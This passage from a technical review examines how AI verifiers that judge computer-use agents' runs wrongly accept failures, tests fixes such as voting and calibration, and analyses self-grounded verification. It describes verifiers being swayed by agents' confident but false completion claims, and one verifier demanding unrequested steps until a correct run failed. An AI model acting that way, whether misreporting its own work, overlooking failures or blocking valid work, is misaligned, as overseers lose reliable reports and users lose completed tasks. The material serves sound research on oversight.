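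Accuracy also fell when the text was gone, which means that the text did more to inform the judges than to mislead them. The figures in the table show by how much. Let w be the share of verdicts that changed from right to wrong, and c the share that changed from wrong to right. Then

w + c = 22.7% and w − c = 7.2%

so w is about 15% and c about 8%. Removing the text spoiled roughly two correct verdicts for every wrong one it repaired. For thoughts alone, w is 6.7% and c is 4.9%, which is much closer to an even split.

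Some of the repaired verdicts were probably on failed runs that the text had led judges to accept. On average, the 27 judges in the main test wrongly rejected 7% of successful runs, or about 3% of all runs. If the twelve judges in this test were similar, at most 3 of the 8 percentage points of repaired verdicts could be successes they now accepted. The other 5 points would be failures they now rejected, although some of these could be due to random variation in a judge's verdicts.

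Sun and colleagues report only accuracy and changed verdicts for this test, not TPR or TNR, so it is unclear whether the judges became less lenient overall. Other failures may have gone from rejected to accepted. Many of the new errors may also have been successful runs that the judges rejected, particularly if the agent's final answer was removed with the rest of the text. A judge that can't see the answer to a question has little basis for accepting the run. This could partly explain why accuracy fell several times as much on web tasks as on average, although Sun and colleagues attribute that drop to the loss of the text the agent typed.

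Removing the actions also caused most of the loss in accuracy. An action such as "click Add to basket" records what the agent tried to do. That record can hide a failure, but it can just as easily expose one, as in the deodorant run.

The agent's account of its run can make a verifier more lenient, but that account is harder to see as the main cause of the results from Andrade and colleagues. Their verifiers were lenient even though they saw none of the agent's reasoning except its closing message.

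A judge can also reject a confident account that has no evidence behind it. *AgentVidBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about videos, tested a judge that scores runs against a list of milestones. For 50 questions, the researchers wrote fake runs that gave the correct answer with plausible reasoning but contained no tool calls or observations. The fake runs scored 0.096 on average, compared with 0.758 for the agent's real runs, and the two sets of scores didn't overlap. A failed run on a computer is harder to spot because it contains real actions and often real progress, but the result suggests that a judge is harder to mislead when it has specific things to look for.

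### Small visual details

Perception is a problem in some runs. Besides the miscounted buns, Andrade and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to count red keys in a picture and post a comment. The verifier noticed that the agent had stopped too early, but not that it had miscounted the keys or put its comment in the wrong place. In one OSReward run, the agent opened Yahoo Finance's statistics page for Nvidia and misread both the value of a figure called beta and the period it covered. To catch such a mistake, a verifier has to read the small text on the page correctly itself.

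Misperception alone should often make a verifier too strict. Suppose a picture shows seven buns and the verifier counts eight. It will reject an agent that correctly answers seven, and it will also reject one that answers six. To accept a wrong answer, the verifier must make the same mistake as the agent or go along with the agent's number without really counting.

Poor perception and a tendency to approve could both contribute. Models trained in similar ways may misread the same images, which would make their mistakes coincide. When a verifier can't make out a detail, its tendency to approve may also lead it to judge that the agent got that detail right.

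Visual aids have made little difference so far. On VisualWebArena, removing the numbered boxes around clickable elements lowered the verifier's TNR only slightly, from 47% to 44%. Removing the red circles that mark clicks in OSReward did not reduce accuracy. But these aids show where an agent can click or has clicked, so they wouldn't help a verifier count objects or read a price.

### Evidence missing from the record

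Some failures don't show on the screen, such as an edit that was never saved or an operation that failed without a warning (Sun, Yu and colleagues, *VeriCUA*, 2026). On OSWorld, their verifier, which can inspect files and settings, accepted 14% of failed runs, compared with 28% for a judge without that access. Part of the improvement came from counting undecided runs as rejections.

In other cases, the evidence existed but the judge may not have received it. In one OSReward run, an agent using the drawing program LibreCAD repeatedly made errors when inserting an image, then saved the file successfully. The drawing was wrong, but the save made the task look complete. A judge that sees only the end of such a run can easily miss the earlier errors.

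A gap in the record doesn't by itself favour acceptance. One error type that Sun and colleagues found in OSReward is rejecting a successful run because the final screen doesn't confirm the result. *trajectory-judge* (2026) gives a clearer example from text-only customer support. Its judge saw only the customer's goal and the agent's final answer, and it flagged 33% of correct runs as faulty, even though its prompt said that being unable to verify something is not evidence of a fault. The prompt also described the job as an audit, which may have biased the judge towards finding faults.

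Missing evidence also can't explain cases like the deodorant run, where the record plainly showed the failure. But it may fully explain why verifiers accept failed runs that depend on a saved file or a hidden setting.

### Separating the explanations

Several of the five explanations could apply to the same run. In the kettle example from the beginning, the verifier might fail to read the 22-dollar price on the results page. It could still reject the run if it used its knowledge of shopping to notice that the agent never sorted by price. Otherwise, it may rely on the agent's statement that the task is done, and training on human approval may make it more likely to do so. The evidence conflicts only with claims that one of these explanations accounts for all of the bias.

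Researchers could measure how much each cause contributes by giving the same verifier the same failed and successful runs and changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Explanation supported if TNR rises |
|---|---|
| Add a description of the normal procedure, written before the model sees the run | Unused knowledge |
| Use a version of the model from before its training on human ratings | Training on approval |
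| Remove the agent's thoughts and closing claims, but keep its actions and any requested answer | Trust in the agent's account |
| State the decisive visual detail in words | Misperception |
| Add the final contents of the relevant files and settings | Missing evidence |

TPR has to be measured too, because a verifier that becomes stricter overall will also reject more failures. The test of misperception needs another control, because a note that the third kettle costs 22 dollars supplies the price shown in the screenshot but also hints that the price matters. A second version of the note could list the prices of all the kettles on the page without singling one out. If the verifier rejects the run only when the note singles out the cheaper kettle, it could use the price but didn't compare prices without a hint. If it accepts the run even with that note, misperception isn't the problem.

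The changes should also be tested together. A description that says to sort by price may not help a verifier that can't read the prices, and readable prices may not help a verifier that doesn't compare them. Each change could therefore appear useless on its own even though the two together would solve the problem.

Researchers can also test a model's perception without asking it to approve anything. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) shows a model a picture of a simple grid world, an action, and four pictures of what might come next, and asks it to choose the right one. The wrong pictures look similar and come from the same run where possible. A tendency to approve can't help the model because there is nothing to accept or reject. A version for computer use could show a document, the action of clicking "Save", and four possible next screens, one of which contains a small error message.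 If a verifier picks the right screen but still accepts runs in which saving failed, it can see the message, so its leniency must have another cause.

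## Which ordinary fixes fail?

Standard ways to get more reliable judgments from a model include asking it to reason step by step, taking a vote and letting it think for longer. Andrade and colleagues tested the main ones against agreement bias on the same recorded runs. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the standard verifier in the second row.

| Verifier | TPR, VisualWebArena | TNR, VisualWebArena | Balanced accuracy, VisualWebArena | TNR, OSWorld |
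|---|---|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 91% | 44% | 67.5% | 60% |
| Step-by-step reasoning (standard) | 90% | 47% | 68.5% | 63% |
| Standard, with two labels instead of three | 90% | 36% | 63% | 61% |
| Standard, majority vote of eight | 92% | 48% | 70% | 62% |
| Written criteria from Pan and colleagues | 83% | 53% | 68% | not reported |
| Standard, with web search | 92% | 44% | 68% | not reported |
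| Extended thinking | 90% | 55% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Extended thinking, majority vote of eight | 91% | 55% | 73% | 71% |

None of these verifiers caught more than 55% of the failed VisualWebArena runs, while self-grounded verification caught 71%.

### Reasoning, labels and criteria

Step-by-step reasoning is meant to make the model check the evidence before it judges a run. It raised the TNR by 3 points on each benchmark. On VisualWebArena, that means the verifier correctly rejected about 14 more of the roughly 480 failed runs. The gain may have been so small because the verifier's written reasoning mostly repeated the instruction, as it did in the deodorant run.

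The choice of labels mattered more. Without the middle label, "partial success", the TNR on VisualWebArena fell from 47% to 36%, while the TPR stayed at 90%. The verifier seems to have labeled about 50 failed runs "partial success" when that label was available and "success" when it wasn't. So a middle label is worth keeping, although the effect on OSWorld was only 2 points.

In the test of 28 scoring templates, scales with more than three levels did no better than three-level scales, and numerical scores were slightly more lopsided than labels. Some templates let the model say it was uncertain, but such answers made up only about 1% of all verdicts.

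Written criteria tell the verifier what to look for. The criteria from Pan and colleagues raised the true negative rate (TNR) by 6 points but lowered the true positive rate (TPR) by 7, so the verifier became stricter but no better at telling successes from failures. It might have used the criteria better if it had seen the whole run instead of only the last screenshot.

### Web search and longer thinking

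A verifier with a web-search tool can look up how people normally do a task, but the tool alone did not raise the TNR. When Andrade and colleagues combined it with extended thinking, the TNR rose from 55% to 61% but the TPR fell from 90% to 73%, making the verifier worse overall.

One likely reason is that VisualWebArena's shop is a private copy with its own catalogue, so a web search can't show whether the shop sells a cheaper deodorant. A search could return general advice on how to shop, but the model already has that knowledge.

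Extended thinking, in which the model works through a long chain of reasoning before answering, was the most useful fix in the table. With the largest thinking budget, the TNR rose by 8 points on VisualWebArena and 10 on OSWorld, and the TPR fell by at most 2. This is a real improvement in judgment, but the verifier still accepted 45% of failed VisualWebArena runs. Other models may gain less. Thinking raised the TNR of Qwen3-235B on VisualWebArena only from 47% to 50%. (The published OSWorld figures for that model are identical in every column with and without thinking, which looks like a copying error.)

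Sun and colleagues also compared models with stronger thinking settings of themselves on OSReward.

| Model | Change in setting | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | No thinking to thinking | 2.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-397B | No thinking to thinking | 0.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Extra high to maximum | 0.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Extra high to maximum | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium to extra high | 1.4 points |

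They conclude that extra thinking helps strong judges least. The comparison only partly supports this, because the Qwen models went from no thinking to some, while the Claude models went from a great deal to slightly more. GPT-5.5 also gained more than Qwen3.5-397B, even though it is the stronger judge. All the gains are small, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether the judges became less lenient.

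### Why more votes do not help

In a majority vote, the developer samples several verdicts from the model and keeps the most common one. The idea goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. As *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) states it, if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority's accuracy rises towards certainty as the panel grows. But if each voter is wrong more often than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

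Let p be the probability that a single sample catches a particular failure. For an odd number n of independent samples, the probability that the majority catches it is

Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. For three votes, this simplifies to p²(3 − 2p).

| One sample | Three votes | Seven votes |
|---|---|---|
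| 20% | 10% | 3% |
| 40% | 35% | 29% |
| 48% | 47% | 46% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% |
| 80% | 90% | 97% |

If the verifier usually accepts the deodorant run, asking it seven times makes acceptance more certain.

Andrade and colleagues sampled eight verdicts per run and found that, on failed VisualWebArena runs, voting caught 48% of the failures, the same as a single sample. They attribute this to the single-sample accuracy of 48%, but that figure is an average over runs, and the effect of voting depends on the probability for each run. Suppose the model catches half of the failures 80% of the time and the other half 16% of the time, again averaging 48%. Seven votes would raise the first group to 97% and lower the second to less than 2%, for a total of 49%. If the model instead always caught 48% of the failures and always missed the rest, voting would change nothing. Since the actual vote left the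 total at 48%, any gains on some runs were cancelled by losses on others.

On OSWorld, the vote caught 62% of failures, slightly fewer than the standard verifier, which caught 63% with a single verdict. The vote did improve on its own single samples, which caught 56%, as the theorem predicts when most failures are caught more often than not. But those samples were drawn at a temperature of 1.5, which makes answers much more random, while the standard verifier ran at temperature zero, where the model gives its most likely answer. The extra randomness made the individual verdicts worse, and voting recovered only most of the loss, using eight times the compute. The same happened with extended thinking, where single samples caught 65%, the vote 71% and the temperature-zero verdict 73%.

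Repeated votes add little for text-only judges too. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, choose the better of two answers. Its accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Accuracy rose slightly even though the single-vote average was below half, which again shows that the average alone doesn't determine whether voting helps. For Qwen models on this test, the correlation between the errors of different samples was at least 0.94, so the samples on a given question were nearly always all right or all wrong.

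### Panels of different models

On OSReward, a vote of the top three judge models reached about 91% accuracy, only about one point above the best single judge, at several times the cost. Sun and colleagues explain that the judges tend to fail on the same difficult runs. If three judges were each right 90% of the time and erred independently, their majority vote would be right 97% of the time.

They also cite agreement among the top judges, whose Cohen's kappa is about 0.71. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. This is weaker evidence, because two judges that were each right 90% of the time would agree mainly by both being right, and their kappa would be about 0.64 even if their errors were independent.

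For 99% of the runs, at least one of OSReward's 27 judges gave the correct verdict. A high figure is expected because some of the judges accept nearly everything and others are strict. Even a pool of two rules, "always accept" and "always reject", would contain the correct verdict for every run, so the 99% figure does not show that the correct verdict could be picked out from the judges' answers.

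Research on text-only judges suggests that choosing models from different companies doesn't solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers, one better than the other. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56. The number of independent judges that n correlated judges are worth is roughly

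n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

so these three were worth about 1.4. Their majority vote was right on 93.3% of one set of pairs, compared with 92% for the average member. On a second set, about safety, the vote was right 68% of the time and the average member 71%, so voting made things worse.

Adding weaker open models to a panel of six frontier models raised it from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But on the first set of pairs, the mixed panel was less accurate than the three strongest judges voting without the others. *SLMJury* (2026) also found little benefit from combining judges, using small models that mark answers right or wrong. The best of ten three-judge juries scored 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single judge, and no debate between judges was more accurate than its strongest member.

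Agreement between verdicts is more useful for deciding which ones to trust. *CUARewardBench* combines verdicts from different prompts and requires them to be unanimous. On whole runs, its acceptances were right 89.8% of the time and its rejections 93.3%, both better than with majority voting. The method probably benefits from combining prompts that lean in opposite directions, since one of the benchmark's two prompts for whole runs made models lenient and the other made them strict. Runs with split verdicts are lost, which is acceptable when filtering training data but not when scoring an agent on every task. The Youtu-Agent Team designed the method after analysing results on the same benchmark, so it may do less well elsewhere.

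### Calibrating the scores

Calibration uses labelled runs to correct a verifier's scores. In Platt scaling, a developer takes runs with known outcomes and fits two numbers, a and b, so that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ax + b))

where x is the verifier's score. The developer then picks a cut-off and accepts the runs above it. Andrade and colleagues fitted the curve on 605 VisualWebArena runs and tested it on the remaining 305.

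Researchers first applied Platt scaling to the confidence that the model stated on a scale from 1 to 10. The true negative rate (TNR) rose only from 37% to 40%, because 74% of the runs had scores in the top bucket. Platt scaling gives equal scores equal probabilities, so a cut-off has to accept or reject all runs with the same score together. Isotonic regression, which fits a series of steps instead of a smooth curve, left the same cluster intact.

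Calibration moved the whole cluster of top scores to a probability between 50% and 60%. This was roughly right, since the published rates imply that about 58% of the accepted runs were real successes. The developer would learn that a top score is weak evidence of success, but not which of the top-scoring runs had failed.

The second attempt used the share of eight sampled verdicts that called a run successful. As mentioned earlier, this raised the TNR from 41% to 68% but lowered the TPR. It worked better than voting because it moved the cut-off. Suppose a single sample catches a failure 30% of the time. Rejecting a run only when at least five of eight verdicts are negative would catch 6% of such failures, while rejecting it after two would catch 74%. If a single sample wrongly rejects a success 9% of the time, the two-verdict rule would reject 16% of such successes.

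Andrade and colleagues warn that a poor cut-off can eliminate the gains, but the two other cut-offs they tried still gave a TNR of 56% and 57%, about 15 points above the uncalibrated verifier. Balanced accuracy was at most 2 points below that of the best cut-off.

The need for labels is a bigger obstacle. At OSReward's rate of about three quarters of an hour per run, labelling 605 runs would take people roughly 450 hours. The test conditions were also favourable, since the same agent produced all the runs on the same websites. Even so, the balanced accuracy was 72.5%, no higher than extended thinking achieved on the full benchmark without labels.

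### Vetoes and regression

*Beyond Consensus* tested two other uses of labels on its text-only judges, which approved far too much invalid feedback on students' programs. A simple majority vote of 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of invalid feedback. A minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four judges reject it, raised that share to 30.9% and accepted 95.5% of valid feedback. The researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

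Requiring fewer votes to reject an item would catch more invalid feedback, but all 14 judges missed the same 26% of it according to the paper's text, or 29% according to a figure caption. Even if one vote were enough, the panel would catch at most about 74%. It would also reject up to 42% of the valid feedback, since the judges unanimously approved only 58% of it.

The veto also gave better estimates of how often each model's feedback was valid. For the six models with human labels, its largest error was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for majority voting. Before the researchers repaired missing labels in the judges' output, majority voting's largest error was 14.8 points, but the missing labels hardly affected the veto.

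The second method is a regression that estimates the judges' error rates and the quality of the feedback together. It uses the earlier formula for a reported success rate, but replaces the agent's true success rate with the share of a model's feedback that is valid. Fourteen judges each assess feedback from fourteen models, and the regression estimates 42 unknowns from the resulting 196 approval rates.

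The regression needs labels even with so many observations. If a judge approves 70% of a model's work, the judge may be perfect and the work 70% valid, or the judge may be lenient and the work worse. Adding judges doesn't distinguish these cases, because the formula fits equally well if all the work is somewhat better and the judges' error rates shift to match. Without labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. With one fully labelled model, the regression matched the best veto, and with five the error fell to 1.2 points. The 1.2 isn't directly comparable with the veto's 2.8, which is the largest of six errors. Fitting on five models leaves only one to test, so 1.2 is an average of single errors.

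The regression corrects only the estimate of an agent's overall success rate. It could lower that estimate from 70% to 47%, but it can't identify which runs failed, so developers can't use it to clean a training set or send an agent back to the search results. It also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it assesses, which is doubtful in computer use.

Step-by-step reasoning, web search and majority voting do almost nothing to reduce agreement bias. Among the fixes that need no labelled runs, only longer thinking and a middle label between success and failure clearly helped. With labelled runs, a developer can set a stricter cut-off or veto, or correct a success rate, but Platt scaling of stated confidence failed even with 605 labels. A stricter cut-off also rejects more runs that succeeded, and no cut-off can catch a failure that the verifier accepts every time.

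## How does self-grounded verification work, and which part matters?

Self-grounded verification (SGV) has the model describe how a task is normally done before it judges the agent's run. Tests by Andrade and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit comes from requesting the description and the judgment separately, and that the choice of model for writing the description matters much less.

### The two steps

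For each run, the procedure is as follows:

1. The developer gives the model the user's instruction, any pictures that belong to it, and the first screenshot, which shows the screen before the agent has done anything.
2. The model writes a general description of how people do such tasks. Andrade and colleagues call this text the prior.
3. The developer starts a new request that contains the instruction, all the screenshots and actions from the run, and the prior.
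4. The model returns its reasoning, verdict and feedback in the same format as the standard verifier.

The first prompt tells the model that it is a helpful assistant with deep knowledge of web navigation or computer work. It asks only how people usually do tasks like the given one, and doesn't mention an agent or a verdict.

The second prompt adds two things to the standard verifier's prompt. One introduces the prior as general knowledge about such tasks, without telling the model that it wrote the prior. The other warns that this knowledge may contain noise or irrelevant information, so the model should use it selectively and consider the specific task and run. Some models did better when the prompt also told them to compare the run with the prior, but the usual request for step-by-step reasoning was generally enough.

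In the formulas, q is the task, τ is the whole run, s is the part of the run that the model sees in the first step, and C is the rest of the prompt. The model writes a text y one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The first step is

k̂ = g( ∏ P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, s, C, q) )

and the second is

r = h( ∏ P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, q, τ, C, k̂) )

Each product is the probability that the model writes a particular text. The function g selects one text as the prior, k̂, and h extracts the score and feedback from the model's second text. Strictly, both functions act on the texts, not on their probabilities. An ordinary verifier uses the second formula without k̂. Since s is only the first screenshot, the agent's actions cannot influence the prior.

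The first request adds little computation because it contains only one screenshot from the run. A developer who judges many attempts at the same task could also reuse the prior, since it depends only on the task and the starting screen.

A prior can be a predicted scene instead of a list of steps. In an experiment with a simulated robot that had to assemble a stand and hang a tool on it, Andrade and colleagues showed the model the starting scene and asked it to predict how the scene should look at a given moment. The model then compared its prediction with the actual image.

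### What the prior adds in the deodorant run

For the deodorant task, the model wrote a prior with seven steps. The table compares them with the agent's actions and with the verdict.

| Step in the prior | Did the agent do it? | Did the verdict call it missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Open the deodorant category | No | No |
| Search for "deodorant killer" | Yes | – |
| Filter the results and sort them by price | No | Yes, the sorting |
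| Find the cheapest product with "killer" on the packaging | No | Yes, the packaging check |
| Open the product page if the packaging is unclear | No | No |
| Add the product to the cart | Yes | – |
| Check out | No | No |

The verifier correctly returned "partial success", which counts as a rejection. It cited the agent's failure to sort by price or check the packaging, but missed that the agent never checked out. Only the missing checkout proved the failure by itself, because the agent could not have bought anything without it. The first search result could have been the cheapest by luck. Including checkout in the prior did not ensure that the model looked for it.

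The prior also seems to change how much weight the verifier gives to a missing step. In the red blanket run, the verifier with the written criteria detected that the agent had not compared prices, but still accepted the run. With SGV, the verifier judged it premature to put a blanket in the cart without comparing prices, and rejected the run.

### Keeping the run out of sight

To find out which part of SGV matters, Andrade and colleagues added its parts one at a time. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on VisualWebArena.

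| Verifier | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, without a description | 90% | 47% | 68.5% |
| Description and verdict in one response | 90% | 49% | 69.5% |
| Two requests, with the verifier's own prompt reused for the first | 85% | 67% | 76% |
| Two requests, with a dedicated first prompt (full SGV) | 84% | 71% | 77.5% |

In the one-response version, where the model could already see the run, it caught only about 10 more of the roughly 480 failed runs, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

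Splitting the work into two requests had a much larger effect. The verifier caught about 87 more failures than the one-response version and wrongly rejected about 21 more successes. With the dedicated prompt added, it caught about 19 more failures and wrongly rejected about 4 more successes. The split accounted for 18 points of the total 24-point rise in TNR.

These results suggest that the model needs more than a reminder to think about the normal procedure, since the one-response version did not work. The benefit also does not seem to depend on a carefully worded first prompt, because reusing the verifier's prompt did not remove most of it. Andrade and colleagues report that a single line asking for general knowledge about the task is usually enough, and that broader descriptions tend to work better than narrow ones.

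Besides hiding the run, the split presents the description as outside information rather than something the model has just written, and it adds the warning about noise. The test suggested earlier, in which a fresh request receives a description written with the run in view, would show how much of the benefit comes from hiding the run.

### An earlier version for maths problems

The maths test described earlier came from work on an older technique, reference-guided grading, in which a judge receives a reference answer alongside the answers it has to grade. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4 wrote the reference itself in a separate request. The researchers used this technique because the answers being graded misled GPT-4 into misjudging elementary maths problems that it could solve when asked separately.

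When GPT-4 solved the problem and graded the answers in the same response, in many cases it made exactly the same mistake as the answers it was grading. This suggests that a judge's own work can pick up errors from the work it is judging. The failure counts, 6 when GPT-4 did both in one response and 3 when it had a separate reference, are weaker evidence. The test had only ten questions, each with the answers in both orders, so the difference could easily be chance.

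Unlike GPT-4's maths references, SGV can't give the judge a finished answer to compare against. To produce one for the deodorant task, the model would have to use the shop and find the cheapest product itself.

### Who writes the prior, and does it matter?

Andrade and colleagues also changed the source of the prior while keeping Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier. These results are again from VisualWebArena.

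| Source of the prior | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (standard SGV) | 84% | 71% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, sampled at high temperature | 84% | 71% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with web search | 84% | 65% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with random noise added | 81% | 68% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model | 82% | 69% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 84% | 70% | 77% |
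| GPT-5 | 84% | 70% | 77% |
| Three priors from Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 70% | 78.5% |
| One prior each from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-VL and GPT-5 | 82% | 76% | 79% |

Every version did far better than the standard verifier, whose true negative rate was 47%. GPT-5 is a much stronger model than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its priors were no more useful. Web search made the priors slightly less useful. So for ordinary web tasks, the quality of the prior does not seem to be the main limit on the verifier.

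Andrade and colleagues conclude that diverse priors improve performance, because the combination of three model families had the highest TNR. Most of that gain seems to come from the verifier being stricter. With the mixed set, it caught about 29 more failures than with three priors from Gemini alone, but it also rejected about 21 more successes, and balanced accuracy rose by only half a point. A verifier that reads three different lists has more steps it can mark as missing. Keeping only the steps that all three models list might reduce unnecessary rejections, but this would need testing.

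The noise test shows that SGV can tolerate some irrelevant text. It is weaker evidence that SGV can tolerate mistakes, because random noise is easier for a model to filter out than a plausible but wrong step. The warning in the second prompt may also have helped, and repeating the test without it would show how much.

A more useful control would give the verifier a prior written for a different task, such as a description of how to edit a forum post when it is judging the deodorant run. If the TNR still rose to nearly 70%, any list of steps would be enough to make the model more careful. If the TNR stayed near 47%, the verifier must be using the specific steps.

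Using extended thinking to write the prior makes little difference to how useful it is. When the verifier used extended thinking, its TNR was 70% with priors written with thinking and 68% with priors written without it. Andrade and colleagues conclude that the first step produces nearly all of the possible gain. That fits the results on VisualWebArena, where a verifier using SGV did about equally well with and without thinking. But on OSWorld, thinking raised the SGV verifier's TNR from 81% to 86% and lowered its TPR by only one point, so the prior alone had not produced all of the possible gain there.

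### What "self-grounded" does not provide

Grounding usually means tying a model's output to outside evidence, such as a document or a measurement. In SGV, the model instead relies on its own beliefs about how people do the task, which contain no new facts about the agent's run.

In the kettle example, if the prior included sorting by price, the verifier could reject the run without noticing the 22-dollar kettle. But it would have the same reason to reject a run in which the agent clicked the first kettle without sorting and that kettle was the cheapest. Skipping the sort makes the result doubtful but doesn't show that it is wrong. A prior also can't help the verifier count buns in a picture. It could lead the verifier to check that the agent clicked "Save", but the verifier couldn't tell from the prior that the save had failed without a warning.

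A prior can also lead the verifier to require steps the user never asked for. In one example from Andrade and colleagues, the user asked how many hours were on the engine of the most recently listed red boat. The agent opened the "Boats" category and answered from the first result. The benchmark's script accepted the answer, but the SGV verifier rejected it and told the agent to search for the boat. The agent searched and gave the same answer. The verifier rejected it again because the agent hadn't opened the listing, although the engine hours were already visible. It accepted the answer on the third attempt.

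That strictness added only a few steps, but in another run it caused a failure. The user would have accepted an answer for either Ohio or Pennsylvania, and the agent's first attempt was correct. But the verifier required the cheapest option across both states. The agent couldn't navigate back to Ohio to compare them, and ran out of steps.

Part of the problem is that the first prompt asks how people *typically* do a task, and the typical way is rarely the only one. For the OSWorld task of switching Chrome to Korean, a prior would almost certainly describe the settings menu, so a verifier that followed it too closely would reject the agent that succeeded with shell commands. *RevisEval* (2025), which concerns text-only judges, similarly finds that fixed reference answers introduce noise when a task has many good answers, so it adapts the reference to the response under evaluation. For computer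 use, a reference adapted to the run could include the agent's mistakes, which is the risk SGV tries to avoid.

The model also writes the prior after seeing only the first page, so it may assume a sorting menu or category that the shop doesn't have. Andrade and colleagues suggest repeating the first step as the task progresses, or writing a separate prior for each part of the task, but leave both ideas to future work.

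### When the model's own reference is wrong

Text-only judges can misjudge answers when they rely on their own mistaken ones. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models judge whether weaker models' answers were correct on 21 tasks, including maths, multiple-choice questions and writing. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, all eleven accepted more answers than were correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average.

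The researchers then measured how closely a judge's ability to answer a question was related to its ability to judge someone else's answer. Let G be 1 if the judge can answer the question and 0 otherwise, J be 1 if its verdict is right, and A be 1 if the answer it is judging is correct. The partial correlation between G and J is

r(G,J|A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A)·r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²)]

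where each r on the right is an ordinary correlation. The formula removes the influence of A because a lenient judge looks accurate whenever the answers in front of it happen to be correct.

With ordinary reasoning, the partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never above 0.5. So judges that could produce the right answer often failed to use it in their judgments, like the verifier that could describe how to buy deodorant. When the judges received their own earlier answers as references, the correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 combinations.

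This stronger connection helps a judge only if its own answers are good. On MMLU Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, judges that wrote their own reference answers did better than judges that used ordinary reasoning only if they could answer more than about half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ between datasets. They warn that a judge may reject a correct response because it doesn't match the judge's own wrong answer, and they recommend the method only for models that are good at the task.

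A simplified calculation shows which kinds of error to expect. Suppose each question has one right answer, and the judge accepts a response only if it matches the judge's own. Let a be the probability that the judge's answer is right, whether or not the response is right. Let m be the probability that a judge with a wrong answer has made the same mistake as the response it is judging. Then

TPR = a and TNR = 1 − (1 − a)·m

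If the judge is right half the time and shares 30% of the other model's mistakes, its TPR is 50% and its TNR is 85%. Most of its errors are rejections of correct responses. Poor references can therefore make a lenient judge look much better if a researcher reports only its TNR. If the judge always makes the same mistakes as the other model, its TNR also falls to 50%.

SGV verifiers compare runs with the prior less mechanically than this, but they can make similar errors. A prior with an unnecessary step could cause a false rejection. A prior that omits a necessary step could let a failure through, particularly if the same mistake about the procedure led the agent to skip that step. In the main VisualWebArena experiment, the agent and the verifier both used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they could easily have shared such mistakes. Priors from Qwen3-VL and GPT-5 should have been less likely to contain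 the same mistakes, but they didn't help the verifier catch more failures, so shared mistakes about procedure were probably uncommon on those tasks. They may be more common with specialised software, where the model's knowledge is weaker.

A reference from outside the model can give a judge information it lacks. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found that models given correct reference answers could accurately judge responses to questions they had answered wrongly themselves. But *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and found that judges often failed to follow a reference that conflicted with what they had learned in training. Ignoring a false reference could be sensible in ordinary use, but a judge that relies on its training instead might also ignore a correct one.

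This leaves two possible explanations for why GPT-5's priors were no better than Gemini's own. Gemini may already have known the right procedures, or it may have ignored GPT-5's priors where they disagreed with its own. A researcher could distinguish these by testing Gemini on tasks where its own prior is wrong and GPT-5's is right. If GPT-5's prior improves Gemini's verdicts on those tasks, an outside prior can correct the verifier's beliefs, which a self-written one cannot.

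## How much does self-grounded verification improve verdicts and agents?

With SGV, all 14 verifiers that Andrade and colleagues tested rejected more failed runs, and most also rejected a few more successful ones. Averaged over VisualWebArena and OSWorld, the true negative rate (TNR) rose from 40% to 65% for GPT-4.1 Mini, from 55% to 76% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 78% to 87% for GPT-5. When verifiers using SGV supervised agents during tasks, the agents did clearly better on VisualWebArena but only slightly better on OSWorld.

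### Verdicts on finished runs

The table gives each rate without SGV and then with it.

| Verifier | TPR, VisualWebArena | TNR, VisualWebArena | TPR, OSWorld | TNR, OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 91% → 84% | 26% → 42% | 100% → 96% | 42% → 60% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 94% → 84% | 31% → 62% | 99% → 99% | 49% → 69% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% → 80% | 42% → 56% | 100% → 99% | 46% → 53% |
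| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% → 84% | 47% → 71% | 97% → 92% | 63% → 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88% → 86% | 52% → 71% | 93% → 88% | 76% → 84% |
| o4-mini | 89% → 86% | 59% → 73% | 87% → 85% | 83% → 91% |
| GPT-5 | 83% → 81% | 71% → 81% | 90% → 90% | 86% → 92% |

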